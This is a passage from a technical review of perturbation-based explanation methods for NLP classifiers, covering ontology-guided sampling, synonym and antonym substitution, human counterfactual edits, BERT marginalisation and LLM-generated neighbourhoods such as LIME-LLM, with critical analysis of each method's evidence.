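Rejecting the pair "use" and "weed" is correct, since she uses orange juice. But the rule depends only on distance, so OnML would pair the adjacent words in "She does not use weed" despite the negation. It also matches words without checking their sense, so "smoke" from a kitchen fire counts as drug use.

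The phrase "not bad" illustrates the effect of the third step. The invented classifier gave it a probability of 0.7, against 0.5 for the empty text. If an explainer always keeps or deletes both words together, only these two versions remain, and the pair gets a coefficient of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The pair gets the same coefficient in a long review whose other words have no effect, whatever the bandwidth. The classifier's accidental output on "not" alone no longer matters, because the explainer never samples that word without "bad". However, the explainer can no longer measure the separate effects of "not" and "bad".

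This would solve a problem with LIME, but only for pairs that the ontology contains. A drug ontology has no link between "not" and "bad". The anchor phrases don't fill this gap, because OnML grows them after drawing its samples.

To grow a phrase, OnML starts from a word such as "not" and adds the following words of the sentence one at a time. It scores each version r and keeps the best one in each sentence. The score is

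IC(r) = (average coefficient of the words in r) · (f(x) − f(x without r)),

where f is the classifier's probability for the class and x is the full text. A phrase that counts against the class can get a high score too. If its average coefficient is −0.1 and deleting it raises the probability by 0.2, the score is (−0.1) · (−0.2) = +0.02, the same as for a phrase with equally strong effects in favour of the class. The score therefore measures strength but not direction.

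The merging step joins tuples that share a word, adds causal words such as "because" that appear between them, and puts everything in the order of the original text. For a mortgage complaint, OnML combined the tuple (loss, application), the anchor phrase "not sending information" and a statement from OLLIE into "a letter in saying loss mitigation application denied for not sending information". This is clumsy but more informative than a list of single words.

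### How well OnML did

Lai and colleagues tested OnML on 9,700 tweets and 13,965 mortgage complaints. They built a second ontology, with 572 terms, for the complaints. A support vector machine classified the tweets with 83.6% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network sorted the complaints into 16 categories with 53% accuracy.

Deleting the highest-scoring explanation from each of 300 tweets about drug abuse reduced classification accuracy by 25.5 percentage points with OnML, 15.5 with OLLIE and 15.0 with LIME. The number of words deleted was the same for LIME as for OnML, so the comparison between those two is fair in that respect.

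Crowd workers also chose the best explanation for each of the 300 tweets and 300 complaints, with four votes per tweet and five per complaint. OnML won on both datasets. The workers saw the correct label and the prediction, but they couldn't know what the classifier relied on, so their votes measure plausibility. The result for the complaints is particularly hard to interpret because the classifier is wrong almost half the time, so faithful explanations of it should often look odd.

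The deletion test is better evidence, but it doesn't show that sampling words in pairs caused the improvement. The ontology also serves as a list of 506 drug-related words, and such words probably determine whether a tweet is about drug abuse. LIME might have done as well if its words had come from the same list, but Lai and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

Building an ontology also takes a lot of work. Lai and colleagues grouped words from their data with a clustering algorithm and then had people remove unsuitable concepts. They had to do this twice, because an ontology for drugs doesn't work for mortgages. They acknowledge that an ontology with rich context is laborious to build and that most contain only a limited number of core concepts. If OnML finds no tuple in a text, the explanation consists only of anchor phrases, so a tweet that uses a new street name for a drug could lose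 the most important part of its explanation.

Finally, OnML still deletes words instead of replacing them, using the ontology to determine which words to delete together. Its samples keep "smoke" and "addiction" together, but it deletes the words around them at random, so most samples are as broken as LIME's.

### When the input is already coded by concept

An ontology fits much better when the input consists of its concepts. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) explains a neural network that predicts the diagnoses of a patient's next hospital visit. The network's input is a list of earlier visits, not the doctor's notes. Each visit has codes from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. The part of a code before the dot names a general condition, and the digits after the dot make it more specific.

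Doctor XAI starts by finding real patients with similar histories. It measures the similarity of two codes by their positions in the ICD-9 tree:

similarity = 2d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2d(L, R)).

c₁ and c₂ are the codes, L is the most specific concept that includes both, R is the root of the tree, and d counts the steps between two points. Suppose that two codes are each one step below a shared condition, which is three steps below the root. Their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Codes that have only the root in common get 0.

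The method then perturbs these similar patients instead of the original one, which makes it more likely that the samples include different predictions. It picks a code at random and removes every code with the same prefix. One patient in the paper has four visits:

| Visit | Before | After removing group 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | (none) |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
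| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

Group 276 contains disorders of the body's fluids, salts and acidity. The patient has seven different codes, which a method could remove in 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The codes belong to three groups, so Doctor XAI has only 2³ = 8 combinations. Each corresponds to a medical question, such as what the network would predict without the fluid disorders. As with the pair "not bad", grouping loses detail, because removing all of group 276 can't show whether the network relies on code 276.2 alone.

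Panigutti and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the samples and used 1,000 patients from an intensive care database to test how well it matched the network, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. They compared removing groups of codes with random noise that changed each code independently.

| Similar patients used | Ontology for finding and perturbing | Ontology for finding only | No ontology |
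|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The ontology helped a lot with 10 or 30 similar patients and hardly at all with 50. Using it only to find similar patients gave no consistent benefit, so the advantage came from the perturbation method. However, the comparison was with random noise, which is a weak alternative. Removing single codes at random would have been a better control, because it differs from Doctor XAI only in ignoring the groups.

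Perturbing coded input can also produce strange samples. The first visit in the example ends up with no diagnoses, whereas real visits in the database have 13 codes on average.

The method avoids the problem of word senses because hospital staff have already read each patient's record and assigned the codes. Someone explaining a classifier of the doctors' notes would first have to work out which condition each phrase refers to, and whether "no sign of acidosis" belongs in group 276.

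### Replacing words with their opposites

For ordinary text, the nearest thing to ICD-9 is a general word network. The best known is WordNet, an English database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. It links these sets to broader and narrower terms, and many words to their opposites. Nobody has to rebuild it for each domain, and unlike OnML's tuples, it can supply new words. But WordNet only lists the senses of a word like "cold", so the explainer still has to determine which one a review uses.

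In *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022) tried replacing words with their antonyms in their explainer, T-EBAnO. The explainer perturbs groups of words, such as all the adjectives in a text, and scores each group's effect from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the group strongly supported the prediction.

Their example is a two-sentence film review, "This film was very awful" and "I have never seen such a bad movie", which BERT classified as negative with a probability of 0.99. Replacing the adjectives with "nice" and "good" made the review favourable and changed BERT's prediction to positive, with an index of 0.999. Deleting the adjectives gave an index of 0.998, so the better sample added little to the explanation in this case.

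The method failed with verbs. It replaced "was" with "differ" and "have" with "lack", which produced "This film differ very awful" and "I lack never seen such a bad movie". "Lack" is the opposite of "have" when "have" means "own", but here "have" only helps to form the perfect tense. BERT's prediction didn't change and the index was 0. That value doesn't measure what the verbs contribute, because the edit didn't reverse their meaning.

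Ventura and colleagues name three limits of antonyms. A word can have several, and the best choice depends on context. Many words, including most nouns, have none. Antonyms also work only for tasks with opposite classes, since no antonym turns a sports report into a business report. The team used deletion in all its experiments and left substitution for future work.

### How people judge automatic synonyms

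Synonyms seem safer than antonyms because a good synonym should preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the synonyms chosen by two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, do so. Both programs replace words until a classifier's decision changes, and both take their synonyms from word embeddings that researchers have adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

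The raters saw each text before and after the change and said how far they agreed that the meaning was the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", where "motorbike" is related to a sense of "ride" that the reviewer did not mean.

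Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler accept only very close synonyms and reject any change that the grammar checker flagged.

| Reviews | Rating before | Rating after | Decisions changed before | Decisions changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences about films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

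With the stricter rules, raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same, and the program rarely changed the classifier's decision. Much of the classifier's apparent sensitivity to wording was evidently a reaction to changed meaning. An explainer that uses poor synonyms would likewise wrongly indicate that a classifier depends on wording when it had responded sensibly to a change in meaning.

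The stricter texts may also be worse than the grammar checker suggests. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that the checker misses ungrammatical verb forms, which many of these texts contain. It also argues that the problem comes from how the programs produce substitutes, so stricter filtering won't fully solve it.

These programs search for replacements that change the decision, and replacements that damage the meaning are more likely to do so. An explainer that picked synonyms without such a search should preserve meaning more often. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives a rough estimate of the difference. It searched for altered texts on which a single synonym swap changes the classifier's decision, then made the same swaps in the original texts. People judged that the swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original texts and 71% of the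 altered ones.

Even 85% is a problem for a method like LIME, which changes many words at once. If each swap had an independent 15% chance of changing the sentiment, ten swaps would leave it intact only about 20% of the time. Automatic synonyms are therefore better suited to changing one word at a time, as leave-one-out does.

### Asking people to make the edits

People can choose the right sense of a word and repair the rest of the sentence. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. Workers were asked to make the text fit its new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They also edited sentence pairs from SNLI to change the relation between the two sentences.

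The workers produced 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs. Many of the edits could not have come from a list of synonyms or antonyms. One worker changed a reviewer's claim that the world of Atlantis was fantastic to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". Others put words of praise in quotation marks to make them sarcastic, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

Two workers edited each review, and they seldom changed the same places. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions both workers changed by the number at least one changed. The overlap averaged 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens, and 16.2% for the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, so explanations based on different workers' versions could differ.

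*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the features that matter. Suppose a review's wording and rating are both negative, and a worker changes only the wording. If the classifier's output stays the same, the classifier may be relying on the rating, so the unchanged output doesn't show that it ignores sentiment.

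Human edits aren't completely natural either. BERT learned to tell edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier may therefore react partly to traces of the editing.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, prefer experts to crowd workers. They recommend that the people who built a dataset edit some of its test examples, making small changes that usually change the correct label. The edited texts made from one original are called a contrast set. The editors should not look at any model's output while they work, because they might adapt their edits to that model's faults.

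Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 edited examples each. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored 94.3% and 93.9%. The edited reviews were no harder for people to understand, so BERT had missed something about how the changed words affect the verdict. A contrast set can expose such faults, but a good score doesn't prove there are none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

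### Edits to one aspect at a time

Reversing a whole review shows that its sentiment matters, which is expected of a sentiment classifier. CEBaB is more informative because its editors changed one aspect of a restaurant review: the food, service, ambiance or noise. They made the aspect positive or negative, or removed all information about it. Abraham and colleagues built a collection of 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews.

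Five other workers then judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement of the aspect matched the goal. Edits that changed only one of the four aspects form pairs, and the effect of the aspect on the classifier N is a simple difference:

effect = N(edited text) − N(original text).

The average effects can be compared with the changes in the ratings people gave. The table shows the rise in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive, with BERT as the classifier.

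| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. BERT puts the aspects in the right order, but it reacts to service almost half a star more strongly than people do. LIME could not produce this result because it cannot change the service from bad to good, and the word "waiter" may get a small coefficient even if the service matters a great deal.

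The editors often had to rewrite much of a review to change a single aspect. A small change in meaning can require a large change in wording, and LIME's distance measure would then place the edited review far from the original. The checks also cover only the four aspects. If an editor made a review more polite or shorter while making its account of the service more positive, the measured effect would include that change too.

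Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test six methods that estimate a concept's influence without edited texts. None clearly beat a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's outputs. To estimate the effect of a good service score with everything else unchanged, the baseline might compare reviews of two different restaurants. Its performance suggests that existing reviews could be an easy source of natural samples, provided that someone has labelled the aspects of enough reviews or trained a model to do so.

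Human editing is too slow and expensive to replace LIME's sampling. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot studies took about five minutes per review and earned $0.65 per edit. At these rates, 5,000 edited samples for one explanation would cost $3,250 and take more than 400 hours. Experts took one to three minutes per example in most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, but 5,000 samples would still take at least 83 hours.

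An explanation by aspects needs far fewer texts. Each of CEBaB's four aspects has two alternative values, so a review needs eight edits. These would cost $5.20 and take 40 minutes at the rates for film reviews. That is reasonable for investigating a disputed decision or testing a classifier before release, but not for explaining every decision as it is made.

### Whether it takes an ontology or a person

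The argument for using ontologies and human editors has three premises: semantic perturbation requires knowledge of meaning, a black-box explainer can't get this knowledge from the text or the classifier, and only an ontology or a person can provide it.

The examples "motorbike" and "I lack never seen" show that changing meaning on purpose requires knowledge, but the classifier is the wrong source for it. An explainer that took its synonyms from a sentiment classifier might swap "delicious" for "hilarious". This would build the classifier's mistakes into the explainer's samples, making those mistakes hard to detect.

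The claim that only an ontology or a person can make these edits is much weaker. Gardner and colleagues (2020) gave a good reason for it, which is that automatic edits that change the correct label mostly require a model that can already do the task. Such models now exist for the sentiment of everyday reviews. A good language model uses the whole sentence, so it can pick the right sense of "cold" and change "but" to "and", which no word network can do. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found that machine-written edits could be better training data than human ones in some settings.

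A word can fit its context without preserving the meaning, though, as "bad" does in place of "good". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) used human ratings to show this for replacements taken from BERT's 48 or 50 most likely words for a gap. A model that only fills gaps is therefore a poor substitute for a list of synonyms, but one that can follow an instruction to change only the service has a better chance.

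Ontologies and people remain useful where a language model lacks knowledge, for example of a company's internal codes or last month's street names. Someone also has to decide which aspects to test, as Abraham and colleagues did when they chose food, service, ambiance and noise. Having people check a model's edits also costs less than having them write the edits. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 for each check of a sentence pair, so three checks cost less than one edit.

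## Letting a language model choose the replacement words

A masked language model can supply replacement words without an ontology or a human editor. BERT is trained largely to predict hidden words, so for any gap in a text it returns a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) and *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) use these probabilities to fill the gap left by a removed word.

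### Averaging over the words that fit

Leave-one-out scores a word by how far the classifier's output falls when the word is gone. Input marginalisation keeps this idea but estimates the output without the word as an average over everything that could stand in its place:

f(x without word i) ≈ Σ_w P(w | the other words) · f(x with w in position i).

Here f is the classifier's probability for the class, and P is BERT's probability for the word w in the gap. The sum is an average that includes the original word. Harbecke and Alt subtract it from f(x) to get the attribution. Kim and colleagues first convert both numbers to log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), which spread out probabilities close to 0 or 1.

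In one of their examples, a classifier rates the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, an empty placeholder, lowers this to 0.890, so the comma looks important. Replacing it with "a" instead barely changes the probability, to 0.977. "Not" lowers it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it reduces the average, which is weighted by BERT's probabilities, by about 0.001.

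Querying the classifier with all 30,522 tokens for every position would be very slow. Kim and colleagues therefore skip words with a probability below 0.00001. This leaves 791 words per position on average, and the attributions correlate almost perfectly with those from the full sum. A review of 20 tokens still needs about 16,000 queries, roughly three times as many as LIME needs.

Harbecke and Alt show that averaging over replacement words can reveal effects that deletion misses. A RoBERTa classifier correctly rates "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" has little effect, but averaging gives it a high attribution. Among 100 replacements drawn from BERT, "familiar", "cold" and "old" left the probability of "negative" at about 1, while "warm", "nice" and "beautiful" brought it below 0.001. One positive word at the start evidently outweighs "thoroughly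 condescending" in the classifier's prediction. But the high attribution of "forced" depends as much on the replacements drawn from BERT as on "forced" itself.

Across whole sentences, replacing words with a language model often gives different attributions from deleting them. The average correlation between the two methods' attributions was 0.60 on a dataset of sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on the grammaticality task CoLA. These correlations don't show which method is better. Harbecke and Alt point out that no general test for explanations exists, and they warn that a language model can write grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

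### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues found a flaw in the formula itself. Let q be BERT's probability for the original word and m the classifier's average output over all other words, weighted by their probabilities. The attribution, in plain probabilities, is then

f(x) − [q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m] = (1 − q) · (f(x) − m).

The first factor depends only on how well BERT can predict the word, not on the classifier. The second factor is the effect of replacing the word.

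In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 with "hot" and 0.05 with any other word in its place, so "hot" decides the outcome. The table shows how the attribution of "hot" would change if only BERT's probability for the word changed.

| BERT's probability for the original word | Average output | Attribution, probabilities | Attribution, log-odds |
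|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 8.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 4.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.788 | 0.16 | 2.35 |
| 0.9997 | 0.950 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |

Predictable words are common. When Pham and colleagues hid one token at a time, BERT's top prediction was the original token 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and 65% in the long passages of MultiRC. BERT gave these correct predictions an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86, so the attribution of a typical predictable word can't go much above 0.19, regardless of the classifier.

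The attribution for "hot" reflects both BERT and the classifier, and a reader who wants to understand the classifier can't separate the two. BERT can infer "hot" when "air balloons" follows, but the classifier might be unable to do so and might depend on seeing the word in the text. The low score could still be defended under Harbecke and Alt's interpretation of the attribution as the value of the information a word adds, because "hot" adds almost none here.

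Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. For "hot", the remaining words, such as "compressed", have a combined probability of 0.0003, so using them brings back the unnatural text that the method was supposed to avoid. Masking "hot", "air" and "balloons" together is more promising, because each is predictable mainly from the other two. Kim and colleagues give a formula for several gaps, but with 791 candidates per gap, two gaps require about 626,000 queries. Pham and colleagues also suggest that marginalisation may suit phrases better than single words.

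The flaw also casts doubt on some of the original evidence. Kim and colleagues count it as a success that words without sentiment got an average attribution of 0.053 with their method, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced the word. But many neutral words are easy to predict, and the method would give them low attributions even if the classifier relied on them.

Training BERT further on film reviews before using it to fill the gaps lowered the attribution of "film" in one review from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier had not changed, although the new attributions look more sensible because neither word expresses an opinion. A BERT trained on film reviews is better at predicting "film", which is enough to lower the word's attribution.

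### Marginalisation against plain deletion

Kim and colleagues tested their attributions by having BERT replace the top-ranked tokens one after another, up to 20% of the text, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. Marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 and 0.528 for two kinds of placeholder, but the comparison didn't include plain deletion.

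Pham and colleagues added it, and ran the test both with BERT's replacements and with deletions.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. Using RoBERTa instead of BERT for the replacements gave the same pattern on film reviews. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics should also favor methods that remove words the way they do.

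Remove-and-retrain avoids part of the problem by training new classifiers on the altered texts. Pham and colleagues removed or replaced the top 10%, 20% and 30% of words in film reviews. Only one of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it favoured deletion, with an accuracy of 74.6% against 76.2% for replacement (lower is better). The results are best read as a tie, because six independent comparisons of equally good methods would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

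Deletion matched human highlights better than marginalisation did. The gap was small for film reviews, where deletion had an F1 score of 0.534 and marginalisation 0.519. F1 combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. On MultiRC, deletion scored 0.232 and marginalisation 0.093. Marginalisation selected only 6% of the marked tokens there, while deletion selected 29%, which fits the finding that BERT predicts words best in long texts.

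Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should greatly change an explanation of the classifier. In film reviews, the attributions of 71% of tokens changed sign with deletion, compared with 62% with marginalisation. The attributions from marginalisation also changed less in size.

These tests used only BERT's ten most likely words for each gap, and the resulting attributions correlated at just 0.72 with those of the original procedure. However, the areas under the curve were nearly the same, and the effect of predictability follows from the formula regardless of how many words the sum includes. Marginalisation therefore needs more queries than deletion, with no demonstrated benefit. This is less surprising given that deleting one token barely reduces accuracy, and that Hase and colleagues found marginalised inputs among the hardest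 for classifiers to handle.

### Filling the gaps in LIME's samples

Natural replacements could help LIME more, because its samples lose about half their words. Pham and colleagues masked words at random, as LIME does, and filled every gap with BERT's most likely word. They then fitted the linear model as usual.

The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on film reviews with the top-ranked words deleted. Lower accuracy is better, and with no words deleted it was 92.6%.

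| Words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

LIME with BERT beat ordinary LIME by 0.1 to 6.6 points here and in six further comparisons where a language model replaced the top-ranked words. But leave-one-out did better than both versions of LIME at 20% and 30%, with far fewer queries.

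The rise in LIME's column from 75.3% to 77.5% is odd, because deleting more words should make the task harder. It may happen because the deletions depend on the class. If "good" disappears only from positive reviews, a new classifier may learn that a remaining "bad" is a clue that the review was positive. Small differences in such a test are therefore weak evidence.

Agreement with human highlights didn't improve. The F1 score was 0.568 for LIME and 0.557 for LIME with BERT, and training BERT on film reviews first made no difference.

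Part of the reason may be that BERT sometimes puts the original word back. LIME's row of digits then marks the word as missing even though the classifier receives it. If BERT restores a word in 40% of the samples that should lack it, and the word has an effect of its own, its coefficient shrinks to about 60% of the correct value. Marginalisation causes the same distortion, which again affects predictable words most.

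### Neighbourhoods written by a large language model

A large language model can follow instructions, so it can do more than fill in the most likely word. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use one to generate all the samples in LIME's neighbourhood. They object that LIME's own samples are only subsets of the original words, so they may not include every class and may miss the classifier's decision boundary. LLiMe uses the classifier's responses to guide the generation until the samples cover every class. The samples can contain new words, and the method also returns the edits that most change the classifier's output.

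When a language model can rewrite the text freely, it is hard to tell which change affected the classifier's output. Suppose the original is "The waiter was rude" and a sample is "Our server could not have been kinder". The output may rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but "waiter", "was" and "rude" are all missing from the sample, and a linear model fitted to many samples like this can't separate their effects.

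*LIME-LLM* restricts the rewriting to prevent this. It explains one text as follows.

1. Choose which words to mask, giving preference to words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
2. Have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, fill the gaps and copy all other words exactly. Each pattern of gaps produces one sample.
3. For ten samples, tell the model to choose words that keep the classifier's predicted class. For the other ten, tell it to choose words that push the text towards another class.
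4. Query the classifier on all 20 samples.
5. Weight each sample by its similarity to the original, taking the average of a word-count similarity and a similarity between sentence embeddings.
6. Fit a penalised linear model to the outputs, with 1 for a word that stayed and 0 for a word that the language model replaced.

The prompt also forbids synonyms for important masked words in the ten class-changing samples. Without this rule, language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when the task calls for "great".

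Keeping the unmasked words fixed limits what a sample can test. In "She have left", an invented example for the grammaticality task, masking only "left" doesn't help because no single replacement word can correct the sentence. Masking "She" can produce "They have left", and masking "have" can produce "She has left". The method therefore attributes the error to both words, which is reasonable because the error lies in their combination, but it doesn't isolate a single faulty word.

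Every method that fills gaps faces a trade-off. Isolating a word's effect requires keeping the surrounding words fixed, but the more of them stay fixed, the fewer natural replacements remain. For example, few words other than "hot" fit naturally before "air balloons". Letting the language model rewrite more of the sentence gives it more options but mixes the effects of several changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) avoids broken grammar by adapting LIME to whole sentences. That may be enough for a long document, but it can't show which word in a decisive sentence mattered, and it doesn't help with a one-sentence review.

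### How LIME-LLM scored

The experiments used BERT classifiers and 150 texts they had classified correctly: 50 film reviews from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 linguistically unacceptable sentences from CoLA. The scores are again ROC-AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
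| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the best score on all three datasets, even ahead of integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals. But on a related score that puts more weight on the top of the ranking, SHAP beats LIME-LLM on SST-2 by 0.455 to 0.425.

LLiMe's result on HateXplain is weak evidence about the method. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 43 of the 50 posts (86%), probably because safety filters stopped the language model from paraphrasing abuse. Such failures are a practical problem for anyone who wants to explain a content moderation system. The failure rate was 4% on CoLA and zero on SST-2, so something else must account for LLiMe's low scores on those datasets.

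All these figures measure plausibility, although the paper treats them as evidence of faithfulness. Choosing correctly classified texts makes it more likely that the classifier used sensible words, but doesn't guarantee it. A classifier can correctly flag a hateful post because the post names a particular group. A faithful explanation would then rank the group's name above the insult.

The main text describes independent human labelling of the highlights for SST-2 and CoLA, but according to the appendix, a Claude model drafted them and two annotators verified them. Another Claude model wrote the samples for LIME-LLM. If both models tend to treat the same words as important, this could raise LIME-LLM's score.

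The results with other language models are compatible with that concern. With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude, LIME-LLM scored higher on HateXplain (0.659 against 0.626), where people made the highlights. It scored lower on CoLA (0.544 against 0.598) and about the same on SST-2. With 50 texts per dataset, these differences could also be due to chance.

### Why LIME scored worse than guessing

*LIME-LLM* attributes LIME's low scores on CoLA (0.255) and HateXplain (0.336) to broken samples that carry no signal. But without any signal, LIME would rank words at random and score about 0.5. Its scores are far below that, so something must have pushed the marked words towards the bottom of its ranking.

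This would happen if LIME explained the wrong class. By default, the official LIME code explains class 1. That class is "acceptable" in CoLA and, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, "normal" in HateXplain. All test texts from these two datasets belonged to other classes. If LIME explained class 1 throughout, a slur would get a strongly negative attribution, because it counts against "normal", and would rank last.

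The same mistake could also explain LIME's score on SST-2, where class 1 is "positive" and half of the test reviews were positive. LIME's ranking would be correct for those reviews and reversed for the rest, so the average should be close to 0.5. The measured average was 0.510.

This is an inference from the numbers, and the paper reports no such mistake. If the inference is correct, LIME's reversed rankings would beat LIME-LLM on HateXplain as well as on CoLA, with a score of roughly 0.66. Rerunning LIME with the predicted class specified would settle the question with little effort. ferret, a library for comparing explainers, passes the target class to LIME explicitly.

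The paper's settings for LIME raise another doubt, because it gives the default kernel width as 0.75 when the default for text is 25. If the experiments really used 0.75, a sample missing one of 20 words would get a weight of about 0.003 instead of nearly 1, leaving LIME almost nothing to fit except the original text. That would make LIME a much weaker baseline than it normally is, though it wouldn't by itself reverse the ranking.

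### When the instructions contain the answer

LIME-LLM's instructions to the language model can also affect the attributions. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The soup was hot and the waiter was rude" a 0.10 probability of being positive. The table shows the probability after one replacement of each kind.

| Masked word | Keep the class | Change the class | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
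| rude | "curt": 0.10 | "charming": 0.80 | 0.35 |
| hot | "warm": 0.10 | "delicious": 0.40 | 0.15 |

The method would report "hot" as a reason for the negative verdict, although replacing it with "warm" changes nothing and the classifier may treat "hot" as neutral. The score rose because the language model, instructed to make the review positive, filled the gap with a compliment. The attribution of "rude" also depends on the instructions. It would rise from 0.35 to 0.525 if they required three quarters of the samples to change the class instead of half.

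The explanation still depends on the classifier, because a word gets no credit if replacing it never changes the output. But the language model determines how extreme the replacements are, and the preference for masking sentiment words means that they get tested more often than other words before any evidence shows that they affect the output.

Twenty samples are also very few. A film review in SST-2 has about 20 tokens, so a linear model with a coefficient for every token has about 21 parameters, counting the constant. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the samples exactly, and the penalty determines which set is used. The paper argues that controlled samples are more informative than random ones, which is plausible, but they can't remove this ambiguity.

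The evidence for the combined similarity measure in step 5 is mixed as well. The paper says that it consistently improves the results, but in the paper's own comparison it did best only on HateXplain. Word counts alone did better on CoLA (0.622 against 0.598), and embeddings alone did better on SST-2 (0.697 against 0.681). The combination has the highest average over the three datasets, but by less than 0.01.

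LIME-LLM is much faster than LLiMe. It explained the 150 texts in just under an hour, with one call to the language model per text, while LLiMe needed 11 hours and 3,550 calls.

### Fluent edits that leave the decision unchanged

Some methods skip the surrogate and present a counterfactual, a single edited text that changes the classifier's decision. Counterfactuals provide a simple test of whether a language model can identify the words a classifier depends on.

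*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) ran this test on BERT with 1,000 film reviews from SST-2 and 1,000 pairs from QNLI, where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question. GPT-4 Turbo edited the texts, either directly or after naming the important words. For comparison, the paper also used CLOSS, which uses the classifier's gradients to help choose among a masked language model's suggestions.

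| Method | Decisions changed, SST-2 | Decisions changed, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 489 | 102 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 88% | 42% | 277 | 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, naming words first | 85% | 26% | 312 | 80 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote more natural text, as its lower perplexity shows, but most of its edits on QNLI did not change BERT's decision. Even fewer did when GPT-4 Turbo named the important words first. Presumably, it chose words that would matter to a person, while BERT relied on others.

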